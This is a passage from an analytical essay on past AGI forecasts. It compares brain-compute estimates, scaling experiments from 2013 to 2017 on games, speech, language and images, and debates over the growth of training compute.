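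The two figures differ by a factor of ten, although he called them surprisingly similar. On a logarithmic scale starting at 375 million images, 10 billion is only about 60% of the way to 100 billion. His figure also leaves almost no time for sleep, since twelve years contain about 105,000 hours. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, as he acknowledged, so 10 billion of them hold much less information than 10 billion separate photographs.

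A bigger problem is that a logarithmic line never levels off, so one that reaches a score of 100% at 100 billion images would exceed 100% with any more. The true curve has to bend before that, and results from smaller collections may not show where.

Suppose a network gets 70% of pictures right after training on 100 million images and 80% after a billion. These results fit a straight line on which each tenfold increase in images adds 10 percentage points, so the score reaches 100% at 100 billion. They also fit a curve on which each tenfold increase removes a third of the remaining errors. On that curve, the score at 100 billion is 91%, and getting to 99% takes about 25 million billion images. We therefore can't tell from these two results whether near-perfect performance is a few years away.

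### Shane Legg's dates

Shane Legg also started from computing power, but he did not think size alone would be enough. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), a blog post from shortly before he co-founded DeepMind, he plotted the speed of the fastest supercomputers over fifty years and predicted about 10^18 floating-point operations per second (FLOPS) by 2020. The prediction was close. The American supercomputer Frontier passed that speed on the standard test in 2022.

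Legg concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. Faster computers would help with that too, by speeding up the search and allowing the algorithms to be less efficient. He thought roughly human-level AGI was most likely to arrive in 2025, with a mean estimate of 2028 and a 90% chance of arrival between 2018 and 2036.

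At the end of 2011 he left the forecast unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. In such a distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Very late dates are more likely than very early ones, which pulls the mean above the mode. Counting in years from the start of 2012, the mode is 13 and the mean is 16, so

e^(*μ*−*σ*²) = 13 and e^(*μ*+*σ*²/2) = 16,

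which gives *σ*² ≈ 0.138 and a median, e^*μ*, of about 14.9 years. Legg's forecast therefore implied even odds of human-level AGI by about the end of 2026 and a 90% chance by 2036. In an interview from the same period, however, he gave 2018, 2028 and 2050 as his 10%, 50% and 90% dates. The medians are close, but the interview allowed for a much longer delay.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023, Legg traced the forecast to about 2001, when he read Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and became convinced that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. Algorithms that could use them would become more and more valuable, so people would look for such algorithms, and each success would attract more investment in computation and data. He expected that during the 2020s people would be able to train models on much more data than a person experiences in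 a lifetime, and that this would eventually lead to AGI. By 2023 he thought this stage had begun, and he gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028.

This argument describes what happened in the 2010s better than Turchin's count does, because it explains why researchers would find suitable algorithms. Its weak point is the lifetime of data. Legg offered that threshold as the time when "big things would start to happen", but the argument doesn't show why AGI should follow within five years rather than thirty.

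In his 2011 post, he also predicted that an "impressive proto-AGI" would come sooner, within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all essentially learned. By 2019, separate networks could do each of these things. In 2022, DeepMind introduced Gato, a single network that could handle text, pictures, games and a robot arm, but not sound.

Legg now forecasts "minimal AGI", which he defines as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Full AGI, which would include exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would come three to six years later. To meet his test, a system must pass a broad set of typical human tasks, and teams of people with full access to it must then fail to find a weak point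 after months of searching.

In September 2026 Legg still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the *Financial Times*. He disagreed with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, who had said that AGI arrived with the model GPT-6 Astra, though in 2009 he had predicted that sceptics would deny AGI when it came. His dates have hardly changed since 2009, but his post that year defined the target only as "roughly human level", so it is hard to say whether the target has stayed the same.

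### Cannell and the universal learner

If the right algorithms are very complicated, fast computers may not help much in finding them. Jacob Cannell (2015), in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, argued that these algorithms are simple. He defended a "universal learning" view of the brain, on which people inherit a learning procedure, a reward system, a rough layout and a small set of innate circuits, and learn nearly everything else. He contrasted this with the "evolved modularity" view, on which evolution supplied many specialised programs for tasks such as recognising faces and choosing mates.

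Cannell's best evidence came from brains with unusual inputs. In 2000 Sharma and colleagues rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally processes sound. It developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than normal. Some blind people navigate by echoes, which they process largely with cortex that would otherwise serve vision. Cannell also pointed out that the genome is too small to specify each connection in a large brain. The main visual area alone has about 200 million neurons, so evolution has to build it by repeating a simple pattern.

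One reader objected that brain regions specialise in much the same way in different people and even in different species. Damage to a particular region can cause a lasting disability, such as an inability to recognise faces, and the young of many mammals show complex behaviour at birth. This rules out a brain that starts blank, but Cannell had allowed for an inherited layout and some innate circuits, so the dispute is about how much those contribute. If they contribute little, a simple artificial learner with enough size and experience should come to do what a brain does, and comparing sizes is informative. Otherwise, a network could match the brain in size and still lack most of its abilities.

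In the discussion below the article, Cannell took 1,000 graphics processors (GPUs), or about 10^15 operations per second, as roughly equal to one brain. He thought 10^13 might be enough with very efficient future technology. He expected the research to cost far more than running the finished system. He guessed that the research would take a million trial "lifetimes" of ten years each, at ten GPU-years per simulated year, for a total of 100 million GPU-years, or about $100 billion.

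### Dettmers's case against a singularity

In July 2015 Tim Dettmers, a deep-learning researcher, used a similar comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. He argued that Kurzweil, who expected computers to match the brain around 2020 and strong AI to follow by 2030, had relied on outdated neuroscience. Kurzweil had multiplied the number of neurons by the number of synapses on each and by the rate at which neurons fire. Dettmers thought this left out most of the brain's computation, because a single neuron resembles a whole convolutional network, the type of network that passes small filters over an image and had won the ImageNet contest.

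He followed a signal through the cell and matched each step to an operation in such a network.

| In the neuron | In a convolutional network |
|---|---|
| Chemical messengers released by one cell meet receptors on the next | Multiplication by weights |
| Charge spreads and combines along the cell's branches (dendrites) | A filter passing over the input |
| A strong local signal, or dendritic spike, boosts its neighbourhood | Max-pooling, which keeps the strongest signal in an area |
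| The cell body combines the signals and responds if the total is high enough | A second filter, then a function that outputs zero for negative totals |
| The cell sometimes fails to fire at random | Dropout, which switches units off at random in training |

Dettmers then estimated the size of the filters. He assumed that a neuron combines signals over five time steps of a thirtieth of a second, because people need about 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably. The brain's most common neurons, some 50 billion granule cells in the cerebellum, have about four dendrites with three branches each, so he gave them filters of 3 × 4 × 5. The cerebellum also has about 100 million much larger Purkinje cells, with some 100,000 synapses each, and he gave them filters of 10 × 1,000 × 5. The total came to 1.075 × 10^21 FLOPS. He regarded this as a lower bound because it left out gene regulation,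 protein signalling, signals that travel backwards through the cell, and the brain's non-neuronal cells.

He anticipated the reply that better algorithms could manage with less. He argued that evolution has heavily optimised the brain because it uses so much energy, and that nobody who doesn't understand how the brain learns can claim to improve on it. He also denied that ImageNet scores showed superhuman vision. A person who can't name a plant can still judge its age and how much water it needs, which networks could not do.

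The other half of Dettmers's case was about hardware. Supercomputer rankings use a test that does not depend much on how fast a machine can move data. On HPCG, a more demanding test, the top-ranked machine of 2015, Tianhe-2, reached only 0.58 × 10^15 FLOPS. Dettmers expected deep learning to do even worse, because the processors constantly have to exchange updated weights. Memory speeds were almost static, and network speeds doubled only about every three years. Tianhe-2 already drew 24 megawatts, a chip factory cost $9 billion, and by around 2025 transistors would be only a few atoms across.

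Getting from 0.58 × 10^15 to 1.075 × 10^21 takes 21 doublings. At about one doubling a year, which he took as Moore's law, computers would match the brain by 2037. At the average pace of the previous sixty years, 1.8 years per doubling, the date would be 2053, and at three years per doubling, 2078. Because both his brain estimate and his speed figure were favourable to the optimists, he thought a date after 2100 was possible, and concluded that a technological singularity this century was unlikely. In later replies to readers, he told one that AGI was at least a century away and probably much further, and another that growth was levelling off and the idea of a singularity was nonsense.

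His hardware forecast was somewhat too pessimistic. In 2025 the fastest machine on the HPCG test, El Capitan, reached about 17 × 10^15 FLOPS, thirty times Tianhe-2's score. This is a doubling every two years, between his middle and slow cases. He was more clearly wrong to expect deep learning to use large machines inefficiently. Tianhe-2 scored under 2% as high on HPCG as on the standard test, but Google trained PaLM at about 46% of its chips' theoretical maximum speed.

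The brain estimate has deeper problems. A reader, Dirk Bruere, pointed out that physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature. A brain running on 20 watts could therefore erase at most about 6 × 10^21 bits per second. Dettmers's figure is a sixth of that limit even if each operation erases only one bit, and an ordinary floating-point operation involves dozens. His number is easier to defend as the computation needed to imitate neurons on a computer, which may be far more than the useful computation they do. Similarly, simulating every water molecule in a river takes far more computation than predicting the river's level.

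Nearly all of the operations he counted also belong to the cerebellum, although he wrote that almost all of the important functions belong to the cerebrum. The few people born without a cerebellum have difficulty with movement and often with speech, but some live fairly independently. If people can reason without most of the operations he counted, his count is a poor measure of what reasoning requires.

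### Whether the brain's operations are the right threshold

Dettmers and the optimists disagreed mainly about the brain's computing power. Dettmers's estimate of 10^21 FLOPS is a million times Cannell's and 100,000 times the 10^16 FLOPS that Turchin adopted as a cautious lower figure. A factor of 100,000 is about 17 doublings, or fifty years at the slow pace of hardware growth Dettmers expected. Published estimates ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOPS, so a forecaster could choose one that put the date when hardware matches the brain almost anywhere between the past and the next century.

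Both sides nevertheless assumed that matching the brain's operations was the event to predict. Legg was a partial exception, since he thought the hardware required depended on the quality of the algorithms. Later models are evidence for his view. GPT-3 could attempt a wide range of language tasks with 175 billion parameters, under 0.2% of Turchin's synapse count. Kimi K2 needs roughly 64 billion operations per token, two for each active parameter. At 50 tokens a second, that is about 3 × 10^12 FLOPS, a tenth of the lowest brain estimate. On the HPCG trend, a supercomputer would not reach Dettmers's threshold until the late 2050s, yet AI is already proving open conjectures in mathematics. Machines are still much weaker at movement, the cerebellum's best-known job, so his threshold may be more relevant to robots than to reasoning.

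The comparison holds up better for training. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that performs 10^16 operations per second performs about 10^25 by the age of thirty. Training runs for leading models reached that total around 2023. Cannell later argued that AI systems began to match people once their training compute was similar to a brain's, and took this as the best confirmation of his 2015 article. The writer Gwern, interviewed in August 2024, saw GPT-3 as the decisive public evidence for the school of Kurzweil and Legg. GPT-3 is good evidence that a simple learner becomes more general as it grows, but much weaker evidence that such a learner reaches human level at the scale of the brain, because the match in training compute depends on choosing 10^16 operations per second. The full range of brain estimates gives lifetime totals from 3 × 10^22 to 10^34 operations, and even with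 training compute growing fivefold a year, developers would take more than sixteen years to cross that range.

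## How returns to hardware and data were measured at the time

A forecaster who uses the brain as a target still needs to know how quickly networks improve as they get more hardware or data. Measuring this requires increasing one resource while keeping everything else the same. Between 2013 and 2017, several research groups published such measurements for board games, speech, text and photographs, usually as side experiments in papers on other topics.

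### Chess and Go before deep learning

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace tried to separate software progress from hardware progress. For games, she collected estimates of how many Elo points a program gains when it runs on a faster machine.

A chess program looks ahead through a tree of possible moves, and searching one level deeper requires about six times the speed. In the 1970s, the programmer Thompson played versions of his program BELLE against each other to isolate the effect of speed. Between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, each extra level added about 200 Elo points, or about 77 points per doubling of speed. Above 2,000, roughly where the best programs stood in 1980, each level added less.

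Later figures are lower and less consistent. In 2008, the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved its tests to machines with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average program gained 120 points. From another rating list, Grace estimated that each doubling of the number of processors added 30–60 points and the new operating system about 30, which leaves at most 30 for the doubled speed. Estimates on chess forums were 60 points for doubled speed. A later test, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, supports the higher figure. A 2013 version of Stockfish gained 189 points from eight times the computation, or 63 per doubling.

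The Go programs of the time evaluated a position by playing many random games from it, so the number of games per move is a good measure of computation. Grace reported tests of three programs, Pachi, MoGo and the much weaker FatMan. In the middle of the range, doubling the number of games per move added about 100 rating points, so a program won about 65% of its games against a copy with half the computing power. Each further doubling added fewer points.

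These figures may be too high, because a program that plays against other versions of itself tends to get an inflated rating. In the Stockfish test, the 2021 version came out 631 points ahead of the 2013 version when the two played each other, but the gap was only 379 points on a list that compared many different programs.

### AlphaGo on 1 to 280 graphics processors

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) tested how AlphaGo's strength depended on its hardware. AlphaGo combined a search with two networks, one to suggest moves and one to judge positions. The researchers ran it on different machines, allowed two seconds per move and rated the versions in a tournament. The last column below shows the rating points gained per doubling of GPUs, compared with the row above.

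| GPUs | CPUs | Search threads | Elo | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 40 | 2,181 | |
| 2 | 48 | 40 | 2,738 | 557 |
| 4 | 48 | 40 | 2,850 | 112 |
| 8 | 48 | 40 | 2,890 | 40 |
| 64 | 428 | 12 | 2,937 | 16 |
| 112 | 764 | 24 | 3,079 | 176 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 40 | 3,140 | 94 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 64 | 3,168 | 42 |

The average gain from 1 to 280 GPUs is 121 points per doubling, but more than half of the total came with the second GPU, presumably because the two networks no longer had to share a GPU. From 2 to 280 GPUs, the average is 60. The uneven gains in the lower half probably come from changes in the number of search threads, the lines of play that the program explores at once. This number dropped from 40 to 12 when AlphaGo moved to several machines and then rose again. On the same eight-GPU machine, going from 1 to 40 threads raised the rating from 2,203 to 2,890.

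Some of the small gains may not be real, because their 95% confidence intervals include a 50% win rate, which would mean no improvement. The four-GPU version won 43% of its games against the eight-GPU version (30–56%), and the 280-GPU version won 53% against the 176-GPU version (39–67%).

The experiment measured returns to the hardware AlphaGo used while playing, not returns to training compute. A separate test of network size comes closer to measuring those. When Silver and colleagues widened the move-suggesting network from 128 to 256 filters per layer, its accuracy at predicting experts' moves rose only from 54.6% to 55.9%. Without search, however, its win rate against an intermediate-sized network rose from 36% to 67%. Inside the full program, the corresponding figures were 53% and 55%. The wider network took 7.1 milliseconds per position instead of 2.8, so AlphaGo could examine fewer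 positions in the same time, which cancelled most of the benefit.

Just before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Miles Brundage noted in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that hardware alone had raised the program's rating from about 2,200 points to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional level. He argued that anyone judging the size of the breakthrough should first adjust for hardware, data and effort. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, while one or two people had built many of its rivals.

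Brundage thought that the one-GPU version of AlphaGo would be only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs. The ratings showed a larger gap. AlphaGo was rated 252 points above Crazy Stone's 1,929, which means winning about 81% of games, even though it had less time per move. Some of this lead came from hardware, since Crazy Stone ran on 32 CPUs and no GPU.

Brundage then extended the trend to about five minutes of thinking per move, 150 times as long as in the test, and got a rating of around 3,500, close to Lee's. Rising from 3,168 to that rating requires 46 points per doubling of thinking time, slightly less than the average of 54 per doubling between 8 and 280 GPUs, so the projection was reasonable. AlphaGo won the match 4–1, but this doesn't confirm the trend because, as Brundage knew, DeepMind had also been improving the program since the test.

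### Hours of speech

*Deep Speech 2* (2015), a paper from the Chinese company Baidu, reports how a speech-recognition network's error rate fell as its training data grew. Baidu trained the network, which had 68 million weights, on random samples of its English recordings ranging from 120 to 12,000 hours. On ordinary speech, the network got 29.23% of words wrong with 120 hours of training data, 13.80% with 1,200 and 8.46% with 12,000. On noisy speech, the error rate fell from 50.97% to 13.59% over the same range.

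The paper describes this as a power law in which ten times the data removes about 40% of the errors. At that rate, halving the error takes about 23 times as much speech. But the figures fit that rate only in the upper half of the range. On ordinary speech, the first tenfold increase removed 53% of the errors and the second removed 39%. The last doubling, from 6,000 to 12,000 hours, removed 11%, compared with the 14% expected at a steady 40% per tenfold increase. This may mean that returns were falling faster than a power law, or that a network of fixed size could not make full use of the extra speech. On noisy speech, the last doubling removed 15%, so returns did not slow at the end.

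Baidu's researchers suspected that variety mattered as much as quantity. They thought adding new speakers, microphones and background noises might help much more than adding hours of audio at random, but they lacked the labels to test this.

The paper also includes a case of nearly linear returns in speed. Doubling the number of GPUs roughly halved the time the network took to go through its training data, but doubling the number of operations did not halve the error.

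### The size of language models

The previous year's forecasts for language models had relied on a few perplexity scores. Jozefowicz and colleagues trained networks of the same design with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 units. The 1,024-unit network had a perplexity of 48.2, so the first doubling in units cut perplexity by 11% and the second by 9%.

The effect of longer training depended on network size. The 2,048-unit network reached a perplexity of 60 after an hour, 47.5 after four hours and 44 after fourteen, but another twenty hours brought almost no improvement. The largest network took about five days to reach 35 and ten to reach 32.5. Each doubling of its training time, up to the full three weeks, cut perplexity by 7–8%, with no sign of levelling off. Someone who had tested only the smaller network could have concluded that more computation would not help.

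*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, January 2017) describes a way to vary a network's size without varying its computation. A large network contained up to thousands of small ones, called experts, and another small network chose a few experts for each word. Adding experts gave the model more weights, but the work per word stayed at about 8 million multiplications and additions.

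On a collection of about 830 million words, a model with 4,096 experts had a perplexity 24% lower than ordinary models that used the same computation. The benefit shrank once the experts held more than a billion weights. Shazeer and colleagues suspected that there was too little text to use the larger models' full capacity, so they repeated the experiment on 100 billion words. Perplexity kept falling up to 68 billion weights, where it was 39% lower than an ordinary model's, but rose again at 137 billion.

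That last model is evidently the network of "about 130 billion" parameters in Turchin's forecast of brain-sized networks. It was a language model, since the translation models in the paper that introduced it had under 9 billion parameters, and it did worse than a model half its size. Turchin's extrapolation to 100 trillion parameters therefore started from a point where adding parameters had already stopped helping.

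Shazeer and colleagues also held size at about 4.3 billion weights and varied the computation.

| Operations per word | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 8.9 million | 34.1 |
| 33.8 million | 31.3 |
| 142.7 million | 28.0 |

Using 16 times the computation cut perplexity by 18%. If this continued as a power law, its exponent would be about 0.07, and halving perplexity would take roughly 17,000 times the computation. But the model that used the least computation needed only 6% as much as the best earlier model trained for the same number of passes through the text, and it slightly beat that model's perplexity of 34.7. The better design had therefore reduced computation by a factor of about 17, slightly more than the 16-fold range covered by the experiment.

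### From 10 million to 300 million photographs

*Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) used a Google collection of 300 million photographs with 375 million labels. Turchin's figure of 375 million pictures is evidently the number of labels. An algorithm had assigned the labels from web pages and users' behaviour, and about a fifth of them were wrong.

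The researchers trained a 101-layer network on 10, 30, 100 or 300 million of these pictures, then trained it further on a smaller set for a particular task, such as object detection (finding and naming the objects in a scene). The scores followed the logarithmic trend that Turchin extrapolated. In object detection, for example, the score rose from 31.9 out of 100 with 30 million pictures to 36.8 with 300 million.

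Two scores are too few to distinguish a logarithmic curve from a power law, which was also a problem for Turchin's extrapolation. At 3 billion pictures, the logarithmic curve gives a score of 41.7 and the power law 41.3, so even an experiment ten times as large might not show which curve fits better.

Each network went through its pictures four times, so the one with ten times as many pictures also had about ten times as much training. This could account for part of the gain, because on the full collection, tripling the training from 1.3 passes to 4 raised the score from 35.0 to 36.8. Label quality also mattered. A network that made 150 passes through ImageNet's 1.2 million carefully labelled pictures scored 34.5, higher than the network trained on 30 million pictures with noisy labels.

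Larger networks gained more, as in the language experiments. Training on 300 million pictures instead of ImageNet improved a 50-layer network by 1.87 points and a 152-layer network by 3. Sun and colleagues used this to explain why Joulin and colleagues, who had trained smaller networks on 100 million Flickr photographs in 2015, saw detection stop improving. They also thought their results understated the value of data, because one training run took two months on 50 GPUs and left no time to tune the settings. They still described the gains as modest for exponential increases in data. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), Mahajan and colleagues found the same logarithmic pattern in 2018 with Instagram pictures.

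### Constantin's survey

In January 2017, Sarah Constantin asked whether AI improved linearly or exponentially with resources. She compared trends in several fields and reached a different answer for each.

| Field | Constantin's finding in January 2017 |
|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Elo rises roughly linearly over time; returns to processing power are roughly linear |
| Arcade games | Scores seem to grow exponentially |
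| Image recognition | A jump in 2012, then slowing; returns are sublinear |
| Speech recognition | A jump in 2011, then roughly linear gains in accuracy over time |
| Translation | No clear trend |
| Other language tasks | Roughly linear gains over time, with no clear benefit from deep learning; returns probably sublinear |

She concluded that in games, exponential growth in computing gave exponential growth in performance. Deep learning mattered because it let programs use faster hardware to play better. She expected machines to far exceed human ability mainly in fields that resemble games, and saw no evidence that existing methods would soon lead to general AI.

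She saw little benefit from deep learning in language, the field that later produced the most general systems. Her language data were yearly scores on small tests, such as the analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, and many of the entries did not use neural networks. A chart of perplexity against model size or computation would have looked much more promising, and Shazeer and colleagues published one that same month.

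Readers persuaded her to replace accuracy with the negative logarithm of the error, and in February she withdrew the claim that image recognition was slowing. All six image benchmarks she plotted showed a rising trend, except possibly MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and some of the trends were clearly linear. By her earlier figures, progress on MNIST slowed even on the new scale, since the best error fell from about 0.75% to 0.4% in the first five years but took another fifteen to reach 0.21%.

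She now concluded that returns to GPUs and training data had been more or less constant in recent years. For ImageNet, she had drawn both her earlier conclusion and her new one from the same results, changing only the scale.

### Elo points and odds

Whether games show linear returns depends on how performance is measured. In Grace's example of chess, as computer speed doubles repeatedly, the number of positions a program examines grows exponentially, while its Elo rating and search depth grow linearly. She noted that progress that slows by one measure always accelerates by some other measure.

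Constantin's claim about linear returns used odds, which rise tenfold for every 400 Elo points. If a doubling of hardware adds *g* points, it therefore multiplies the odds by 10^(*g*/400). Linear returns require this factor to be 2, so

*g* = 400 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 120.

If each doubling of hardware adds a constant *g* points, the odds follow a power law in hardware with exponent *g*/120. The odds grow faster than linearly when *g* is above 120 and slower when it is below. The table applies this to the measurements above.

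| Measurement | Elo per doubling | Exponent | Hardware needed to double the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, more processors | 30–60 | 0.25–0.5 | 4 to 16 times |
| Chess, BELLE below 2,000 Elo | 77 | 0.64 | 2.9 times |
| Go programs before 2013 | about 100 | 0.83 | 2.3 times |
| AlphaGo, 2 to 8 GPUs | 76 | 0.63 | 3 times |
| AlphaGo, 8 to 280 GPUs | 54 | 0.45 | 4.7 times |

All of these are below 120, so returns were sublinear even in odds, and the inflation of ratings between similar programs suggests that the true values are lower still. Constantin's conclusion needed an exponent of one. She was right that the odds grow exponentially over time when hardware does, but this happens with any positive exponent. AlphaGo's results give 120 only when averaged over the whole range from 1 to 280 GPUs, which includes the exceptional first doubling.

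Changes in Elo ratings over time are also hard to attribute to hardware. Constantin linked a jump in chess ratings in 2008 to faster machines. The Swedish association did change its hardware that year, but Grace noticed that a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, entered the list at the same time, and that two other rating lists jumped without a hardware change.

AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* raises the possibility that chess programs are a poor guide to general intelligence. By its very rough calculation, people would gain about 300 Elo points per doubling of brain size, which would multiply their odds of winning by more than five, an exponent of 2.5. However, the calculation starts from a correlation between people, and hardly any two healthy adults differ in brain size by a factor of two. It also assumes that larger brains cause better play. The calculation is a reason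 to doubt that every method scales like a chess program, but it isn't a measurement of returns.

### Accuracy and the logarithm of the error

For tasks with a perfect score, suppose the error follows a power law in the resource *C*:

error = *k* × *C*^(−*a*).

Taking logarithms gives

−log(error) = −log *k* + *a* × log *C*.

The negative log error is then a straight line with slope *a* when plotted against log *C*, however small the error becomes. Accuracy, which is one minus the error, flattens on the same plot. The speech results from *Deep Speech 2* show how much the choice of measure matters. The last column is the estimated share of ten-word sentences with no mistakes, assuming that mistakes are independent.

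| Hours of speech | Words right | −log₁₀(error) | Ten-word sentences without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 70.8% | 0.53 | 3% |
| 1,200 | 86.2% | 0.86 | 23% |
| 12,000 | 91.5% | 1.07 | 41% |

Measured by word accuracy, the second tenfold increase in data produced about a third of the gain of the first, 5 percentage points against 15. Measured by negative log error, it produced two thirds of the first gain. Measured by whole-sentence accuracy, the two gains were almost the same, at 19.5 and 18.7 points. Depending on the scale, the same results could be used to argue that progress in speech recognition was stalling or that it was steady.

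Which of these scales is best depends on the purpose. Grace observed that a percentage point of accuracy is probably worth more to users of translation software when the program is near 90% accuracy than near 30%, which is a reason to prefer the logarithm of the error to plain accuracy. To predict whether AI could speed up its own improvement, she suggested measuring output on the same scale as input.

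### Were marginal returns to GPUs constant?

Constantin's February conclusion has a different problem, because her plots had time, not computing power, on the horizontal axis. If Moore's law continues, a straight line on a log scale means logarithmic returns to computing, but she took it to mean roughly linear returns.

Because computing power (*C*) was growing exponentially, a negative log error that rises linearly with time also rises linearly with log *C*. Each doubling of computing power therefore adds the same amount to the negative log error.

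The return to one additional GPU was therefore falling. Under the power law, multiplying the hardware by a fixed factor always reduces the error by the same proportion, so going from 10 GPUs to 20 has the same proportional effect as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The first step adds 10 GPUs and the second adds 1,000, so each GPU added in the second step contributes, on average, a hundredth as much to that reduction.

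ImageNet results allow a rough estimate of the exponent. In Shakirov's series, the winning error halved about every 1.4 years, while the training compute of milestone systems doubled about every six months. If compute explained the whole improvement, halving the error would have taken 2.8 doublings, or about seven times the compute, which gives an exponent of 0.36.

That estimate is probably too high, because better designs also reduced the error. The winning network of 2015, for example, used shortcuts between layers that made very deep networks easier to train. Suppose, for illustration, that better designs had the same effect as one extra doubling of compute per year. The exponent would then be 0.24, and halving the error with hardware alone would take about 18 times the compute. The plot would look the same, so it could not show what more GPUs alone would have achieved.

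Constantin's January conclusion that returns in image recognition were sublinear was thus closer to the truth than her correction, although she had based it on accuracy, which would have flattened anyway. Her practical advice in February was still mostly sound. She expected that doing the same things "but more so" would bring steady improvements for a while, which is true only if "more so" means multiplying resources each year rather than adding the same number of GPUs.

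### What a careful reader could have concluded by 2017

None of these experiments found better than linear returns, apart from AlphaGo's second GPU and a jump that coincided with extra search threads. Forecasts that relied on exponential returns to hardware or data therefore had no support. The claim that deep learning was about to stop improving had little support either. Where performance levelled off, the researchers had usually increased one resource and kept another fixed. Extra weights stopped helping when there was too little text, and extra training stopped helping a small network. Extra photographs helped a shallow network less than a deep one. In each case, increasing the other resource as well brought further gains.

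The natural forecast was that performance would keep improving as long as model size, data and computation all kept multiplying, and that progress would slow if they did not. This would have been fairly accurate, since researchers later fitted scaling laws of the same general form over much wider ranges of compute.

It was much less certain how far the trends would extend. The speech experiment covered a hundredfold range, the photograph experiment a thirtyfold range, and the language-model experiment a sixteenfold range of computation. Turchin's forecast of brain-sized networks needed a far larger increase in compute than any of these. Methods that worked also tend to be published more often, and Grace warned that progress on well-defined measures probably overstates the progress people care about.

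The experiments gave even less information about general ability. Sun and colleagues came closest to testing it, since their larger photograph collection improved performance on four tasks, from naming objects to locating people's joints. But all four tasks involved pictures, and the network needed further training for each. Brundage had written a year earlier that researchers had found general methods for building narrow systems, which was not the same as finding methods for building general ones.

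Near-term progress therefore depended largely on whether computing power, network size and data would grow together, which they had not done in the preceding years. Sun and colleagues pointed out that GPUs and networks had grown a great deal in the five years since AlexNet, but researchers were still training most image networks on the same million pictures.

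## How fast the resources grew, and what limits them

When returns are sublinear, steady progress requires resources to keep multiplying. Any forecast for the 2020s therefore depended on how fast companies would increase the computing power used for each new model, and for how long.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, which estimated the training compute of 15 well-known systems. When a system's paper gave enough detail, they counted the additions and multiplications for one training example, tripled the count to include the step that works out how to change the weights, and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise they multiplied the number of processors by their top speed, the training time and an assumed efficiency, usually a third. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.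 One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations.

Training compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program that learned only by playing against itself. That is about 18 doublings, one every 3.4 months, or roughly a factor of ten each year. A 2019 addendum covering data back to 1959 found a doubling time of about two years up to 2012. Better chips contributed to the faster growth after that, but the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

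Amodei and Hernandez picked systems that used a lot of compute for their time, so the trend describes the high end of compute use. Some of the most important work needed very little compute. The Transformer, the 2017 network design that later language models use, took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total.

OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. The largest training runs used hardware worth less than $10 million, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Companies also used most of their neural-network computing to run finished models, and they could switch some of it to training. Greg Brockman told a congressional hearing that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five more years.

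### Carey and Garfinkel

Two replies on the AI Impacts website questioned this. Ryan Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out what the trend would cost. Compute was growing tenfold every 0.97 years, while the price of computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Spending on the largest experiment therefore had to grow, in powers of ten per year, by

1/0.97 − 1/4 ≈ 0.78 to 1/0.97 − 1/12 ≈ 0.95,

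which is a tenfold rise every 1.05 to 1.3 years. (Carey used a slightly wrong formula and got 1.1 to 1.4.) He put AlphaGo Zero's cost at about $10 million. He assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and that the US government could spend $200 billion. This was 1% of GDP, about the share it had once spent on the Manhattan Project. By his figures, companies would reach their ceiling in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in five to six. Specialised chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper could stretch the limit to about ten years.

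Carey also noted that, if the trend continued, a single experiment would use as much compute by about 2022 as simulating a brain for eighteen years. The median published estimate for simulating a brain was 10^18 operations per second, which over eighteen years comes to about 6.6 million petaflop/s-days.

Ben Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that if people had underestimated how fast compute was growing, they had also overestimated its returns. Someone in 2018 who assumed that compute doubled every two years would have counted 2.6 doublings from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. There had really been 18, so each doubling had contributed only a seventh as much progress as that person thought. Garfinkel expected progress to slow fairly soon and to be underwhelming when it did. He pointed out that people who study other fields, such as drug development, usually see it as bad news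 when research spending rises fast and output stays steady.

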